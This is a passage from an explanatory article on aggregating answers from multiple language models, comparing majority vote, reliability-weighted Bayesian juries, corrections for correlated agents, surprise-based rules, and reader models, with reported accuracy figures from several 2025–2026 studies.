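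On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU test, the best of 15 models answered 85% of the questions correctly, and at least one model was right on 97% of them. A rule that always picked the right answer when any model gave it would score 97%, but getting close to that is hard. Chen also trained programs to choose a model for each question on an easier mix of tests. The programs did barely better than always using the best model, because a question's wording was little help in predicting which model would be right. Some of the rare right answers are probably lucky guesses, which no rule could reliably pick out.

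### Estimating reliability without knowing the answers

A plain majority vote gives a weak model as much influence as a strong one. The Bayesian remedy is to weigh votes by reliability, which normally requires questions with known answers. Rozza, Mambelli and colleagues (2026), in *A Jury, Not an Electorate*, instead estimate reliability from how the models agree and disagree:

1. Collect the models' answers to many questions.
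2. Start with a guess at each model's reliability, meaning its chance of being right.
3. For each question, use those reliabilities and Bayes' rule to calculate how likely each proposed answer is to be right. Assume that the models err independently and that a mistaken model is equally likely to give any of the other proposed answers.
4. Set each model's reliability to the average probability of the answers it gave.
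5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the reliabilities stop changing.

On a new question, a model with reliability π adds this weight to its answer, where k is the number of other answers proposed:

weight = ln(πk / (1 − π))

With two proposed answers, a model with 70% reliability has a weight of 0.85, the same as the 70% advisor in the first section. With three answers, a model with 90% reliability has a weight of 2.89, which is more than the combined weight of 2.08 for three models with 50% reliability, at 0.69 each. A model with reliability below 33% has a negative weight, so its support for an answer counts against that answer.

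Rozza and colleagues tested this "jury" on 1,560 questions with nine small models of up to 3 billion parameters. Majority vote was right 63.0% of the time. Accuracy rose to 71.4% when they sampled eight answers from each model, so that an undecided model could split its vote. Adding the estimated weights raised it to 76.9%. Weights calculated from known answers did no better, at 76.2%.

The best single model scored 75.0%, or 75.3% with repeated sampling on the mathematics problems. Nearly all of the jury's advantage came from those problems, where the strongest model overall happened to be weak. The jury was also badly overconfident, averaging 99.1% confidence in its answers. It treats the eight samples from one model as separate evidence and the nine models as independent, so it counts much of the same evidence several times.

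### When a group of weak models takes over

The procedure can fail badly if several voters are versions of one model. Berti-Equille (2026) used 13 agents in *Where Is the Truth When AI Agents Disagree?*, each a small open model with its own prompt or tools. Six were built on Llama 3.2 and got 43 to 49% of the MMLU questions right, while four were built on Qwen2.5 and got 76 to 83% right. The other three each used a different model.

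A procedure much like the jury's scored 50.0%, while majority vote scored 62.4%. The Llama agents usually agreed, so step 3 treated their answer as probably right, and step 4 then raised their estimated reliability. The procedure's answer matched the Llama group's most common answer on 98.8% of the questions.

Berti-Equille's remedy divides each agent's weight by the number of agents built on the same model. If all six Llama agents say B and all four Qwen agents say A, each group now has one vote in total, and the other three agents decide. This raised accuracy to 71.6%. On 10,000 questions, accuracy rose less, from 67.4% to 70.7%.

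The corrected rule does worse than majority vote when the largest group of agents is also the most accurate. Adding ten imperfect copies of the strongest agent raised majority vote's accuracy from 61.2% to 80.8%, but the corrected rule stayed at 71 to 72% because it discounted the copies. Berti-Equille found no way to tell, without known answers, whether the largest group is the most accurate. With 20 known answers, choosing the best single agent gave 80.5% accuracy on MMLU, better than any of the combining rules.

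The table compares the rules across several tests. The weighted rules for Kohli's panel used known answers to set the weights, and finding the best single model always requires known answers.

| Test and panel | Majority vote | Weighted rule | Best single model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed questions, nine small models (Rozza and colleagues) | 63.0% | 76.9% | 75.0% |
| MMLU, 13 related agents (Berti-Equille) | 62.4% | 71.6% | 82.3% |
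| MNLI, nine models (Kohli) | 72.0% | 72.2% | 71.8% |
| RewardBench, nine models (Kohli) | 92.7% | 92.7% | 95.5% |

A panel sometimes beats its best member, even when the members share errors. In *SynthAVE* (2026), which checked product data for online shops, 21 combinations of model and prompt counted as only 2.6 independent votes, yet the panel beat every member. In the Colombian law test, however, a vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, while the best one scored 90.5%.

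### Rules that look for surprising answers

Another family of rules tries to find the right answer when most voters miss it. Suppose voters expect 75% to choose A and 25% to choose B, but the vote is 60% to 40%. The "surprisingly popular" rule picks B because it got more votes than expected. The reasoning is that people who know the right answer often also know which mistake is common. Bayesian Truth Serum likewise asks each voter to predict how the others will vote.

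Liu tested these rules in *Bayesian Truth Serum for LLMs?* with four models on 871 code-review items. Every version was about one percentage point less accurate than a majority vote. Liu attributes this to shared training data, which makes the models' errors dependent. However, the Truth Serum versions reduced calibration error by 21 to 32%, apparently by moderating the most extreme confidence. They may therefore be more useful for judging how far to trust a vote than for choosing the answer.

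*Beyond Majority Voting* (2025) proposes a related rule that uses the models' voting patterns on many questions instead of asking them for predictions, and reports that it consistently beat majority vote. In later tests, the rule scored higher than majority vote with the nine small models (69.1% against 63.0%), but lower with Berti-Equille's agents (52.6% against 65.0%) on TruthfulQA, which offers popular misconceptions as wrong answers.

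Hossain and colleagues tried using judges' shared errors to decide which majority decisions to trust, and also found no method that consistently beat counting votes. Giving less weight to a small group of judges' support helped when those judges failed together, but made results slightly worse when errors were mostly unrelated.

### Asking one model to read all the answers

A model that reads the candidate answers can use their reasoning, which a vote ignores. In *Candidate supply and answer selection shape the value of LLM judging* (2026), a model ranked a fixed set of candidates, and its first choice beat majority vote on all five question sets. The gains ranged from 4.3 points on MMLU-Pro to 10.6 on MuSR, a test of reasoning about long stories.

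When more than 62.5% of the candidates were right, but not all, reading lowered accuracy by 3.2 points, because the reader sometimes rejected a correct majority answer. Rules that combined the vote count with the reader's ranking also beat majority vote, by selecting right answers that were outnumbered. A reader is therefore most useful when the right answer is present but uncommon, and a vote is most useful when right answers are common. Neither can select a right answer that no candidate gave, though a reader that writes its own answer might still find it. *The Majority is not always right* (2025) uses reinforcement learning to train a model to do this.

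Combinations of long answers are harder to score. In *An Inspectable LLM Council for Multi-Model Research Answer Aggregation*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) had Grok 4.6 combine reports by GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Opus 5 on 100 research questions. The combined reports scored 70.98 out of 100, only 0.47 above Opus 5 alone, a difference that could be chance. Grok had been told that agreement doesn't establish truth, but the combined reports still met only 51.1% of the criteria that exactly one of the three original reports had met.

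A conventional program can also learn to weigh features of the written answers. In *Learning to Trust the Crowd*, Kallem (2026) trained one on about 3,200 questions with known answers. Given answers from three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, it beat majority vote by 8.1 points and the best single model by 4.6. Its features included scores for the quality of the reasoning, but similarity between the answers mattered most, so it still relied heavily on agreement.

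Questions with known answers can also show which voters are worth using. The method in *Stopping and Routing LLM Judge Panels* (Zhu, Xie and Rao, 2026) adds a judge only if that judge improves on the predictions from those already chosen. On a test of flawed computer programs, the method used 1.7 judges on average and was right 99.0% of the time, compared with 96.2% for the full panel. On two other tests it kept a single judge. The full panel did better on difficult mathematics, and no method was best on every test.

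### The lone dissenter with a good reason

A rule that uses only votes can't distinguish a dissenter that has found the decisive flaw in everyone else's reasoning from one that has made an arithmetic slip when the votes are the same. Even so, when the right answer was present but wasn't the clear favourite, the jury was right 55.5% of the time, against 6.2% for majority vote. But it does this by giving more weight to models with good records, so it would still overrule a usually weak model that had the best argument.

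Only something that can check that argument can recognise it. Suppose nine models, each right 70% of the time, answer a two-option question, and eight say B while one says A. If their errors were independent, A would have a probability of about 0.3%. If their errors are so correlated that the nine count as only two independent votes, each vote's log-odds weight should shrink from 0.85 to about 0.19, which raises A's probability to 21%.

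Suppose a reader checks the dissenter's argument and finds no fault. If such checks find no fault in 85% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones, the odds on A rise by a factor of 8.5 and its probability goes from 21% to 69%, so the rule should choose the lone dissenter's answer. If the rule had counted the nine votes as independent, the same check would have raised A's probability only to about 2%.

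The reader should probably not see the vote count while it checks. In the critique experiment in the previous section, small models lost much of their ability to tell sound criticism from unsound when they were shown a panel's wrong verdict. But hiding the count doesn't make the reader independent of the other eight models. If it learned the same misconception, it may find a fault in the dissenter's argument that isn't there.
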